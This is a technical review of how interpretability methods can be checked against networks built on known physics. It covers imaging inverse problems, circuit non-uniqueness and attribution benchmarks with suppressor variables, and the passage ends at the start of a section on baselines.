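# Testing interpretability methods on physics and imaging networks with known forward models

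## What is a known forward model, and what are interpretability methods asked to recover?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps governed by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers can read every weight and every intermediate value (the *activations*) and still not know what they mean. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the usual approach as three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Testing is the weak step because, they write, faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and several convincing accounts have turned out to be false.

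One partial remedy is to work with networks whose data come from known physics, such as networks that reconstruct CT scans or solve differential equations. Engineers call the written rule for that physics a *forward model*. It provides some of the facts that are missing for other networks, but it doesn't specify what the network does with its data.

### The missing answer key

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotion, using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights and no training. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and fits a simple classifier to the activations to predict whether each review is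 favourable. The classifier does better than expected for a network that has learned nothing about sentiment. The paper collects similar results for most of the main interpretability methods, and *Position* (2026) makes the same criticism of two of them.

One precaution is to run every analysis on a *null network* as well, meaning an untrained network or one trained on another task, and to discount any result that appears in both. This detects when a method identifies a mechanism in a network that has none, but it is much less useful when a mechanism exists and the method identifies the wrong one.

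In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the different interpretations that fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible sub-network. Eighty-five computed XOR perfectly on their own, and these had an average of 535.8 interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

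Méloux and colleagues concede that somebody who only wants to predict or steer a network may not need a unique explanation. But the lack of one is a serious problem when scoring interpretability methods, because a method that returns any of the 85 sub-networks passes the usual test. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally that a checking procedure becomes trustworthy by separating true mechanisms from false ones, and that nobody has the true mechanisms needed to test it on the models people care about.

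### Forward models and inverse problems

Wang (2025), in *User Manual for Model-based Imaging Inverse Problem*, writes the forward model as y = A(x) + e. Here x is the object, A is the physics of the instrument, y is the measurement and e is noise. Going from x to y is usually a routine calculation. The *inverse problem* is to go the other way and estimate x from y when A is known. (If A is unknown too, the problem is called blind, as Kamyab, Azimifar and colleagues note in *Survey of Deep Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2020).)

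In a blurred photograph, x is the sharp scene, and A replaces each point with a weighted average of its surroundings. Knowing the blur is not enough to undo it exactly, as Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) show in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*. Blurring nearly erases fine detail, so reversing it means multiplying what remains of that detail by a very large factor, which also amplifies the camera's noise by the same factor.

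A CT scanner measures the total X-ray absorption along each line through the body, over many angles. With too few angles, different bodies can give identical data. For example, a body made of a two-by-two grid of cells might be scanned only along its rows and columns. If the two cells on one diagonal each have absorption one and the other two have zero, every row and column totals one. Swapping the diagonals gives the same totals. Changes to the object that leave the measurement unchanged, like this swap, make up the *null space* of A.

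Holograms lose information in another way, because the camera records the light's brightness but not its phase, meaning where each point of the wave is in its cycle. *Physics-based self-supervised learning of a deep network...* (Brault, Riedel and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope in which light passes through a nearly transparent sample, such as a bacterium, that absorbs a little of the wave and delays it. The forward model computes how the wave travels to the camera and what brightness the sensor records. The lost phase held most of the information about the delay. Simply propagating the recorded pattern back to the sample by computer produces a sharp image with an out-of-focus ghost on top of it, called the twin image.

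In each case the measurement must be combined with a *prior*, an assumption, separate from the data, about which objects are likely. An engineer can write a prior by hand, for instance as a rule that images consist mostly of smooth patches with sharp edges. A prior can also come from examples. A trained network learns one from its training images, which is one reason why knowing A is not enough to determine what the network computes.

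Knowing A makes testing easier because researchers can choose the true object first and compute the measurement from it. Brault and colleagues drew artificial bacteria, computed how each would diffract light, and added noise. This gave them 9,000 holograms, each paired with the true object behind it.

### The networks

*Reconstruction networks* take a measurement and return an estimate of the object. *A Brief Introduction to Solving Inverse Imaging Problems with AI* sorts them by where they use the physics. A fully learned network maps y to x in one pass, without applying A to check the result. A plug-and-play method alternates between a step that uses A to make the estimate fit the data better and a step in which a separately trained network cleans up the image. An unrolled network has a fixed number of these alternations as its layers, which are trained together.

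*Phase recovery and holographic image reconstruction using deep learning in neural networks* (2017) used a fully learned network to reconstruct objects from single holograms, without any model of how light waves interfere. *Learned Primal-dual Reconstruction* (2017) addressed how to build the forward model into the network. Brault and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They feed the network a hologram already propagated back to the sample. During training, they run the network's output through the forward model and compare the result with recorded holograms, so they need no true images. These differences matter a good deal for interpretability because the designer of an unrolled network knows where the forward model A is applied, whereas a fully learned network may have no such place.

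A *diffractive network* computes with light. A light wave carries the input image through a stack of thin plates, and each plate delays the wave by a different amount at each point. These delays serve as the network's weights and are set by training. Detectors behind the last plate measure brightness, which is the network's output. Light travels between the plates by the same physics as in holography, so anyone with the plate designs can calculate the light field at any depth in the stack.

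*Physics-informed neural networks*, or PINNs, solve differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as temperature changes over space and time. The PINNs studied in *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar, 2026) take a position and a time and return the value of the solution there. Training penalises the network for violating the equation at sampled points and for failing to match the initial and boundary conditions. The known rule is the equation, which is part of the training objective, and there is no measurement to invert.

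Finally, some networks are *transformers trained on physical data*. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, processes a sequence of items and moves information between them through a mechanism called attention. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) examines one that works on jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. QCD is the theory of the strong nuclear force, which shapes these jets.

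### The methods

*Attribution* methods score each input or internal part of a network by how much it contributed to an output. On an image, the scores form a heat map, often called a saliency map. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Others delete or disturb inputs and measure how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues point out that gradients give only a local approximation, that disturbed inputs can make a network behave in ways it never does on ordinary data, and that some published methods produce maps that hardly depend on the network at all.

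A *linear probe* is a linear regression from a layer's activations to some quantity, such as the steepness of a wave. If the regression predicts well on held-out data, the layer contains the quantity in an easily readable form. Later layers may not use that information, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

Probes can find only what researchers choose to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are meant to find features without that choice being made in advance. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few of them, in the hope that each direction represents one recognisable thing. The dictionary is usually larger than the layer because networks seem to represent more features than they have units. Patil and colleagues use 512 directions for a layer of 128 units, though about 170 of those directions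 are active at a typical point, which is more than a few. The approximation also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary, and the model's performance dropped to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

*Activation patching* is an intervention, a deliberate change inside the network. For example, one runs a language model on "the capital of France is", swaps in a single activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that activation carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The method can't detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. It can also miss a part that matters in normal running, because a backup pathway may compensate when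 that part is disturbed.

In *automated circuit discovery*, a program treats the network as a graph of parts and connections, uses such interventions to test which of them a chosen behaviour depends on, and discards the rest. Researchers claim that the remaining subset, called a *circuit*, carries out the behaviour. They judge the circuit by how closely it reproduces the full network's output and whether it includes anything unnecessary or omits anything that matters. Testing every connection in a large network is slow, so faster versions estimate the effects from gradients, which is less accurate.

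### Three kinds of ground truth

"Ground truth" can mean several things in this field, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

*Known physics* means that the process behind the data is known. For example, Patil and colleagues studied Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen into shocks while viscosity smooths them. They solved the equation with a conventional numerical method and calculated from that solution how strong the smoothing is at every point. They did this separately from the network because a PINN's output is a weighted sum of its last layer's activations, so a quantity computed from the output would correlate with that layer whether or not the network had learned any physics.

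A trained network has a *known input-output map* if we can write down exactly the function it computes, in a form simple enough for a person to calculate the right answer to a question about the network. We require a simple form because the weights of any network already specify its function exactly. The XOR network has a known input-output map on its four clean inputs, where a four-row truth table fully describes its behaviour.

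*Known internal computation* also covers the intermediate steps and their locations. The cleanest way to get it is to build the network by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One of its programs computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". On the string "xacx", the second of the model's four layers marks each letter as an x or not, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The third averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The first and last layers do nothing. We can therefore tell that a method is wrong if it assigns this computation to the first layer, without judging how plausible its explanation is.

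The method families differ in how much of this they require.

| Method | What it returns | Ground truth required to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Scores for inputs or internal parts | Known input-output map for inputs; known internal computation for parts |
| Linear probes | How well a layer predicts a quantity | Known physics, for the quantity's true values; known internal computation for any claim that the network uses it |
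| Sparse autoencoders | A dictionary of directions | Known physics to match directions to quantities; known internal computation to show that they are the network's own variables |
| Activation patching | The change in output after a swap | None for the change itself; known internal computation for what the activation is said to carry |
| Automated circuit discovery | A circuit | Known internal computation |

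The entry for attribution is strict because physics determines which X-rays passed through a tumour, but not how much the network relied on them. A reconstruction network might have drawn the tumour partly from its prior, because its training images had tumours in similar places. A heat map that highlighted exactly the rays that passed through the tumour would then agree with the physics but be wrong about the network.

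## Does knowing the physics tell us what a trained network computes?

Knowing the forward model A is not enough to determine what a trained network computes. A network can reconstruct objects very accurately from the measurements A produced, but it need not contain A or the inverse of A to do so. Researchers therefore can't judge an interpretability method just by whether it finds one of them.

The conclusion could mean that the network's overall map from measurement to object is the inverse of A, or that some step inside the network computes with A. A blurred image of two pixels is enough to show why neither claim follows from the premises.

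### Noise and priors change the best map

Suppose each pixel of a two-pixel camera records 0.8 of its own brightness and 0.2 of its neighbour's. The forward model is then the matrix A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.2, 0.8]]. Its exact inverse has 4/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 off it, so we undo the blur by multiplying each reading by 4/3 and subtracting a third of the neighbouring reading. A scene with brightness (1, 0) produces the readings (0.8, 0.2), and the inverse turns them back into (1, 0).

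Real readings include noise. If noise adds 0.1 to the first reading and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the camera records (0.9, 0.1), and the exact inverse returns (1.17, −0.17), increasing the errors from 0.1 to 0.17.

To do better we have to say how large the noise is and which scenes are likely. Suppose the noise in each reading is Gaussian with variance σ², and the brightness of each pixel, measured from its average, is independently Gaussian with variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a scene x given the readings y is proportional to

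exp(−‖y − Ax‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖x‖² / 2τ²).

The first factor is large when the scene fits the readings, and the second when the scene is typical. Taking logarithms, the most probable scene is the one that minimises ‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖², where λ = σ²/τ². The term λ‖x‖² is known as a ridge penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)x = Aᵀy, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A and I is the identity matrix, so the estimate is

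x̂ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy.

Because everything here is Gaussian, this is also the *posterior mean*, the average of all possible scenes weighted by their probability given the readings. No other estimator has a smaller expected squared error.

With λ = 0.1, the matrix that multiplies y has about 1.11 on the diagonal and −0.20 off it. It turns the noisy readings (0.9, 0.1) into (0.98, −0.07), which is much closer to the true scene. The blur preserves the sum of the two pixels but shrinks their difference to 0.6 of its size, so the exact inverse multiplies the difference, including its noise, by 1.67 to restore it. The ridge estimate multiplies it by only 1.30, so it amplifies the noise less.

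A different prior can change the computation more. Suppose the brightnesses of neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else changes. Then σ²C⁻¹ replaces λI in the formula, where C is the covariance matrix of the pixels. The best matrix now has 0.70 on the diagonal and +0.25 off it.

| Conditions (same blur throughout) | Weight on a pixel's own reading | Weight on its neighbour's reading |
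|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Noise variance 0.1, independent pixels of variance 1 | 1.11 | −0.20 |
| Noise variance 0.1, pixels of variance 1 with correlation 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.25 |

A network trained on these scenes should average neighbouring readings, which gives them positive weights, although the inverse of the blur gives them negative ones. Someone who looked for the negative weights would not find any, and might conclude that the network had failed to learn the physics when it was performing as well as possible.

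We can't reliably infer the physics from the network either. The matrix with entries 1.11 and −0.20 is also the exact inverse of the matrix for a different, noiseless camera, which has entries of about 0.93 and 0.17.

Practical reconstruction networks are in the same position. Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues (2022), in *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees*, point out that the usual supervised training objective doesn't include A explicitly. A affects training only through the training pairs, which also reflect the noise and the choice of objects. With a squared-error objective and unlimited data, they write, the network approximates the posterior mean. For Gaussian scenes and a linear A, we can calculate that mean, so we know the network's input-output map if training has worked. Nobody can write down the prior for photographs or CT scans, so we have no formula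 to compare with the network.

Even without noise, knowing the forward model A does not always tell us what a trained network computes. Genzel, Gühring and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Exact Recovery for Tomographic Inverse Problems via Deep Learning*, trained networks on simulated, noiseless CT scans with 131,072 measurements for an image of 262,144 pixels. Their best network reconstructed this kind of image to near numerical precision. It cannot have applied the inverse of A, because a linear A with fewer measurements than pixels has no inverse. It must have learned from the training images how to fill in what the measurements left undetermined.

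### One map, many possible layers

Suppose we do know the overall map. A linear network with two layers multiplies the measurement by a matrix W₁ to get its hidden activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output, so its map is W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix G, we can insert G⁻¹G, which equals the identity, between the layers:

W₂W₁ = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁).

A network with layers GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ therefore gives the same output on every input, but its hidden activations are different.

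A network could compute the ridge estimate for the blur, with λ = 0.1, in at least three ways. One network could multiply the readings by Aᵀ in its first layer and by (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ in its second. Its first layer would then be the forward model, because this A equals its own transpose. Another could compute the sum and the difference of the two readings, then scale them by 0.91 and 1.30 and recombine them. A third could pass the readings through its first layer unchanged and compute the whole estimate in its second. The answer to whether the network "contains A" differs across the three, but neither comparing outputs nor fitting a linear probe can tell them apart. Their outputs are identical, and each hidden layer is an invertible linear function of the others, so a linear regression predicts any quantity equally well from all three.

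In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of solutions for two-layer linear networks. Hidden activations can vary so much between these solutions that Braun and colleagues could make the activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

Most networks are not linear, and this reduces the freedom. A common design passes each hidden unit through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Because the ReLU acts on units one at a time, an arbitrary G no longer preserves the output. Several exact changes still do. We can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. We can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit with no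 outgoing weights at all. Braun and colleagues found that changes of this kind were enough to make the pattern of similarities between a network's activations bear no relation to its task. (Diffractive networks have a comparable freedom, since different phase plates can perform equally well.)

Training may not choose among these solutions at random, and the same analysis gives some support to this. All the linear solutions with the smallest weights have the same pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer, so they differ only by a rotation or reflection of that layer. Solutions that best withstand small random changes to their weights are restricted in a similar way, but good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs don't fix this pattern. Training from small initial weights tended to produce the restricted sort of solution in the ReLU networks too. But even a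 rotation can change what each unit does. In the blur example, one rotation of the smallest-weight solution has a unit for the sum and a unit for the difference, while in another each unit mostly represents one pixel.

### Shortcuts in the training data

The network may also be less accurate than assumed, because researchers usually measure accuracy on objects like those in the training set. Deng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between physical and content priors in deep learning*, tested networks on other kinds of objects. The networks reconstructed transparent objects, which delay light without absorbing it, from the brightness pattern a short distance behind them. The researchers trained the same architecture twice with the same simulated optics, once on handwritten digits from MNIST and once on varied photographs from ImageNet. The scores below are correlations between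 the reconstruction and the true object, where 1 is perfect.

| Test objects | Trained on digits | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.9998 | 0.964 |
| Photographs | 0.578 | 0.932 |
| Faces | 0.758 | 0.969 |
| Circuit layouts | 0.866 | 0.942 |

The network trained on digits made photographs and faces look like digits, with flat patches and mostly empty backgrounds. Deng and colleagues then tested how well each network had captured the propagation of light. For objects this faint, the forward model multiplies each level of detail in the object by a known number, so they estimated these numbers from each network's reconstructions and compared them with the theory. The network trained on photographs came close except at fine detail, but the digit-trained network was far off.

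They also used an optical bench to image a star of thin spokes. At certain distances from the centre, where the known numbers change sign, light and dark stripes swap places in the recorded pattern. A network that only sharpened edges would leave the spokes broken at those distances. The network trained on photographs joined the spokes correctly, but the one trained on digits did not.

On digits, the network that had captured less of the physics scored higher. Deng and colleagues describe it as having memorised its examples. It could also have learned a very strong prior, which is appropriate if every future object will be a digit, and the experiment doesn't really distinguish the two. Either way, a near-perfect score is poor evidence that a network has inverted the forward model. For the other network, both tests examine outputs, so they show that its overall map behaves like an inverse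 of the optics but don't locate any layer that computes propagation.

### Is there one correct explanation to find?

Researchers can read and change every activation in a network, so inspection might determine the mechanism even if the physics doesn't. Méloux and colleagues tested whether inspection leads to a single answer. They found their 85 perfect sub-networks for XOR by looking for circuits first and interpreting them afterwards. They also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of units that could hold its variables.

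This is reasonable to try because different algorithms for the same task have different intermediate steps. For example, one can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". To check a proposed match between a network's units and an algorithm's steps, researchers apply activation patching to those units, make the same swap in the algorithm, and see whether the two outputs agree. The share of swaps on which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. This test is stricter than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs because it requires the intermediate steps to have the right effects.

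Méloux and colleagues still did not find a unique answer. They found 159 perfect matches in the XOR network, covering two different algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks in their wider experiments had exactly one perfect match. In part of a larger network trained on handwritten digits, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced that part's behaviour without error.

The problem gets worse if the search can define variables using more complicated functions of a layer. Most earlier work allowed only linear functions, but in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any invertible function. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm perfectly. In practice, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, on a task where the model must work out which of two people received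 a drink. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on an assumption about how networks store information. The usual assumption, that they store it linearly, may be a good one, but a high score can't confirm it. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler functions were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the function needed may provide some evidence that the score alone does not.

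Some of the ambiguity comes from how we describe a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four binary inputs. One circuit checks whether the first two inputs are equal, whether the last two are equal, and then whether those two results agree. Another checks the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies it to the output. Although these look like different algorithms, each circuit translates exactly into the other, because the first pair's result and the final answer determine the second pair's result. To prefer one, we need a view about which variables and interventions are natural. Geiger and colleagues think the best way to pursue such questions is to ask which description helps with prediction and generalisation.

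### Replies to the uniqueness problem

One reply is that counting circuits exaggerates the problem, because different circuits may carry out the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token (a word or piece of a word) from earlier in a sequence. The researchers varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

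As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that six of them used different parts for the two rules, and checked that their tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that they missed separate mechanisms in the copying task. However, they compared connections between components, so different computations could still occur at particular positions in the text or within a component. Their result also addresses only the number of circuits, not the separate problem that hundreds of logical interpretations fit a single XOR circuit.

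Another reply is that there are several valid explanations and that this is not a defect. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare this to biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies molecules, and neither has the only true account. They argue that different ways of dividing up a network may suit different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or understanding how it generalises. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the best explanation also depends on the concepts its reader already has. An explanation used for crude interventions may need much less detail than one used to guarantee performance.

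*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to reconcile this variety with the need to score methods. Researchers can choose which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, but once they have chosen, which explanations do best is an objective matter. If several tie, the method should report all of them. The paper adds that even if each network has one true algorithm, as some people believe, they still need evidence that singles it out. Preferring the simplest explanation will not always single one out, since two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other.

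The paper separates two causes of ties, which call for different remedies. Sometimes the data are too weak to choose between candidates, and it helps to allow fewer of them. If a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, researchers need more varied interventions. Known physics mainly helps with the first problem, by suggesting a short list of quantities to look for, such as Aᵀy or the mismatch between y and Ax. But that list is an assumption and may omit what the network uses.

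Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They generate many variants of each network and compare the variants' activations. If the networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other network about as closely as it resembles its own source. They tried this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using four algorithms based on sorting and two based on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The method can group networks sensibly without solving the uniqueness problem, but Sun and Toneva needed networks with known algorithms to confirm this.

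### How to obtain a known internal computation

One way to get such a network is to build the computation into its architecture, as the designers of unrolled networks do. In the CT network of Genzel and colleagues, the correction that follows each trained image-cleaning network takes the current image x, simulates its scan with the forward model, subtracts the real scan y, converts the mismatch back into an image by a standard method called filtered backprojection, and subtracts a multiple of the result from x. (The organisers of the competition for which they built it had withheld the scanner's geometry, so they first had to estimate it from the training data.)

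They suggest that high accuracy is possible only with the forward model built in, though they call this claim debatable. If it is true, a version of the original inference holds, but only for networks in which someone has built in A by hand. The cleaning networks between the corrections remain as opaque as any others, and training also sets the size of each correction. Mukherjee and colleagues warn against assuming that an unrolled network still carries out the algorithm that inspired it. They write that unrolling is only a way to choose an architecture, and that training generally does not make the network minimise the original algorithm's objective.

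Compiling a program into a network's weights, as Tracr does for transformers, specifies every step of the computation. This provides the most complete ground truth for checking an interpretability method, but the weights come from a programmer's design rather than ordinary training.

The remaining option is to intervene on the network during training. Suppose we want one hidden unit of the blur network to hold the sum of the two readings and another to hold their difference. We run the network on the readings (0.8, 0.2) and replace the first unit's activation with its value from a run on (0.5, 0.9). The sum is now 1.4 and the difference is still 0.6, so the ridge estimate should be about (1.03, 0.25). We penalise the network for any other output and repeat this with many pairs of readings. In a linear network with two hidden units, these swaps remove nearly all the freedom in G. Each unit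 can still change its scale, but the two can't exchange or mix their contents.

Sun and Toneva used a technique from this family to make 100 variants of each of their six hand-written networks, with different weights and architectures but the same intended algorithm. This training gives less certainty than compiling, because the swaps test only the variables and inputs that somebody chose, and a larger network may have spare units that the swaps don't test.

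## How accurate are attribution maps when the right answer can be calculated?

Checking an attribution map over a network's inputs requires knowing the input-output function, but not the steps inside the network. This makes attribution the easiest family of methods to check against physics. It is still difficult, because the several attribution formulas often give different scores for the same function and input.

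### What the formulas measure

Suppose a function f takes n inputs and returns one number. (If a network returns an image, we first choose which pixel or region to explain.) Most of the formulas compare the actual input x with a *baseline* b, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever we want to explain.

| Method | Score for input i | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | How fast does the output change if we change this input slightly? |
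| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | How much would this input contribute if the slope here held all the way from zero? |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ) | How much does the output change if we remove only this input? |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at b + t(x − b) dt | How much of the change in output is due to this input if all inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline? |
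| Shapley value | Σ k!(n − k − 1)!/n! · [f(S and i) − f(S)] | How much does this input add, on average, if we switch the inputs on one at a time in every possible order? |

In the last row, S is a group of k inputs that excludes i, and the sum runs over all such groups. The term f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

Kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the speed squared, shows how much the answers can differ. An object of 4 kg moving at 3 m/s has 18 joules. With zero mass and zero speed as the baseline, the scores are:

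| Method | Speed | Mass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12 | 4.5 | (different units) |
| Gradient times input | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Occlusion | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The gradient measures sensitivity, in joules per unit of speed or mass, so it isn't a share of the 18 joules. Occlusion attributes the full 18 to each input because removing either one leaves no energy. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values always add up to f(x) − f(b), but here Integrated Gradients attributes 12 joules to speed while Shapley values attribute 9, and no physical fact about the object determines which is correct.

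Every method except the gradient gives the same scores for a linear function if the baseline is zero, but people still disagree about whether those scores are right.

### A sensor that contains no signal

Suppose one sensor records a signal s plus independent stray light d, so its reading is y₁ = s + d. A second sensor, shielded from the source, records only the stray light, so y₂ = d. The best decoder is y₁ − y₂, which has weights 1 and −1 and recovers s exactly. If the readings are (3, 2), the decoder returns 1, with the first sensor contributing 3 and the second −2.

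The second reading alone does not help predict s. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable* because it is used to cancel noise in another input. It can even have the larger weight. For example, if the second sensor picked up only half of the stray light, the best decoder would be y₁ − 2y₂.

In 2014 Haufe and colleagues, who worked on brain imaging, proposed converting a decoder's weights into a *pattern* that shows how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the formula, which for a single signal is

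a = Σw / Var(ŝ).

Here w holds the weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the readings and ŝ is the decoder's output. If s has variance V and d has variance D, then

Σ = [[V + D, D], [D, D]] and Σw = (V + D − D, D − D) = (V, 0).

The output equals s, so its variance is V and the pattern is (1, 0). This pattern is the forward model for the signal, because one more unit of s adds one to the first reading and nothing to the second. The weights (1, −1) describe the inverse, which calculates s from the two readings.

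### Is the suppressor's score a mistake?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose that an attribution method should mark an input as important only if that input is statistically associated with the target. They give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex affects its output. A doctor who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease.

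However, −2 is exactly what the second sensor contributes to the decoder's output. If that sensor were covered and read zero, the output would rise from 1 to 3. By itself, the second reading gives no information about s, but once we know that y₁ is 3, learning that y₂ is 2 tells us that s is 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppressors in this way, although it concludes that ordinary Shapley values are misleading.

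The pattern provides little information about the decoder. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the decoder's weights only through its predictions. Suppose we add a third sensor that also records d. The decoders y₁ − y₂ and y₁ − y₃ then always agree, so both have the pattern (1, 0, 0), but a fault in the second sensor ruins only y₁ − y₂.

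Deleting inputs to see which ones matter doesn't settle whether a suppressor variable should get a non-zero score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that two standard tests of this kind necessarily give it one, because they measure influence on the model.

The correct contributions are 3 and −2 if we want to know what the network computes, while (1, 0) is a correct answer to a question about the physics. Wilming and colleagues are right that people often mistake one for the other, so their benchmarks measure a real risk, but a low score doesn't mean that a method has misdescribed the network.

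The same distinction between weights and patterns matters inside networks. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), erasing a concept from a layer requires removing the direction given by its pattern. Removing the direction of a detector's weights disables that detector, but another linear detector can still detect the concept. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder corresponds to the weights and the decoder to the pattern.

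### Image benchmarks with suppressors

Haufe's group has built a series of benchmarks in which any importance given to a suppressor counts as an error. For the first, Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images made by adding a class-dependent pattern, a distracting pattern and random noise. Most of the methods they tried could not distinguish the class pixels from the suppressors. These included SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. Haufe's pattern and methods derived from it did best.

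*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended this to tasks that a linear model can't solve. Its networks classified images containing a T-shaped figure, an L-shaped figure or both, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, the shapes had fixed positions. In another, they moved and rotated. In a third, both shapes were present, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign or opposite signs. A correct map highlights only pixels that belong to the shapes. The noise was independent from pixel to pixel in one version and blurred in another. Blurring creates suppressors, because a network can then use the pixels next to a shape to estimate the noise underneath it.

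The researchers tested 16 methods on three network designs, using a baseline of zero wherever a method needed one. For comparison, they scored maps made without access to the network, including the output of simple edge detectors. No method was consistently best. Blurred noise lowered the scores in most cases, and with it an edge detector beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and on the task with two shapes. This is a bad result for the methods, but the moving shapes were unusually easy to see, because the researchers had made them strong enough for every network to reach 80% accuracy.

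Two later papers tried to fix the problem. Gjølbye and colleagues fit a linear model to the network around one input, as LIME does, and then apply Haufe's conversion using nearby training images. Their method, PatternLocal, clearly beat the other attribution methods on the two harder tasks. On moving shapes in blurred noise, it still did no better than the edge detectors. They also showed examples of brain scans with artificial lesions that have no sharp outlines. Edge detectors failed on these, and PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did. However, the researchers tuned every method's settings on images with known answers, and nobody has such answers for an ordinary network.

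Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, instead removed the correlations between pixels before training, testing five transforms on 8-by-8 versions of the images. Three of them raised the average scores almost to the level for independent noise, though the gains varied a lot between methods and networks. They also worked out the best decoder for a two-sensor problem like the one above. In that problem, the three transforms that did well on images all left some weight on the suppressor. The only transform that removed it was among the least effective on images. They conclude that the approach offers no general protection. Each transform also requires a newly trained network, so a better map may describe a different computation.

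### The choice of baseline

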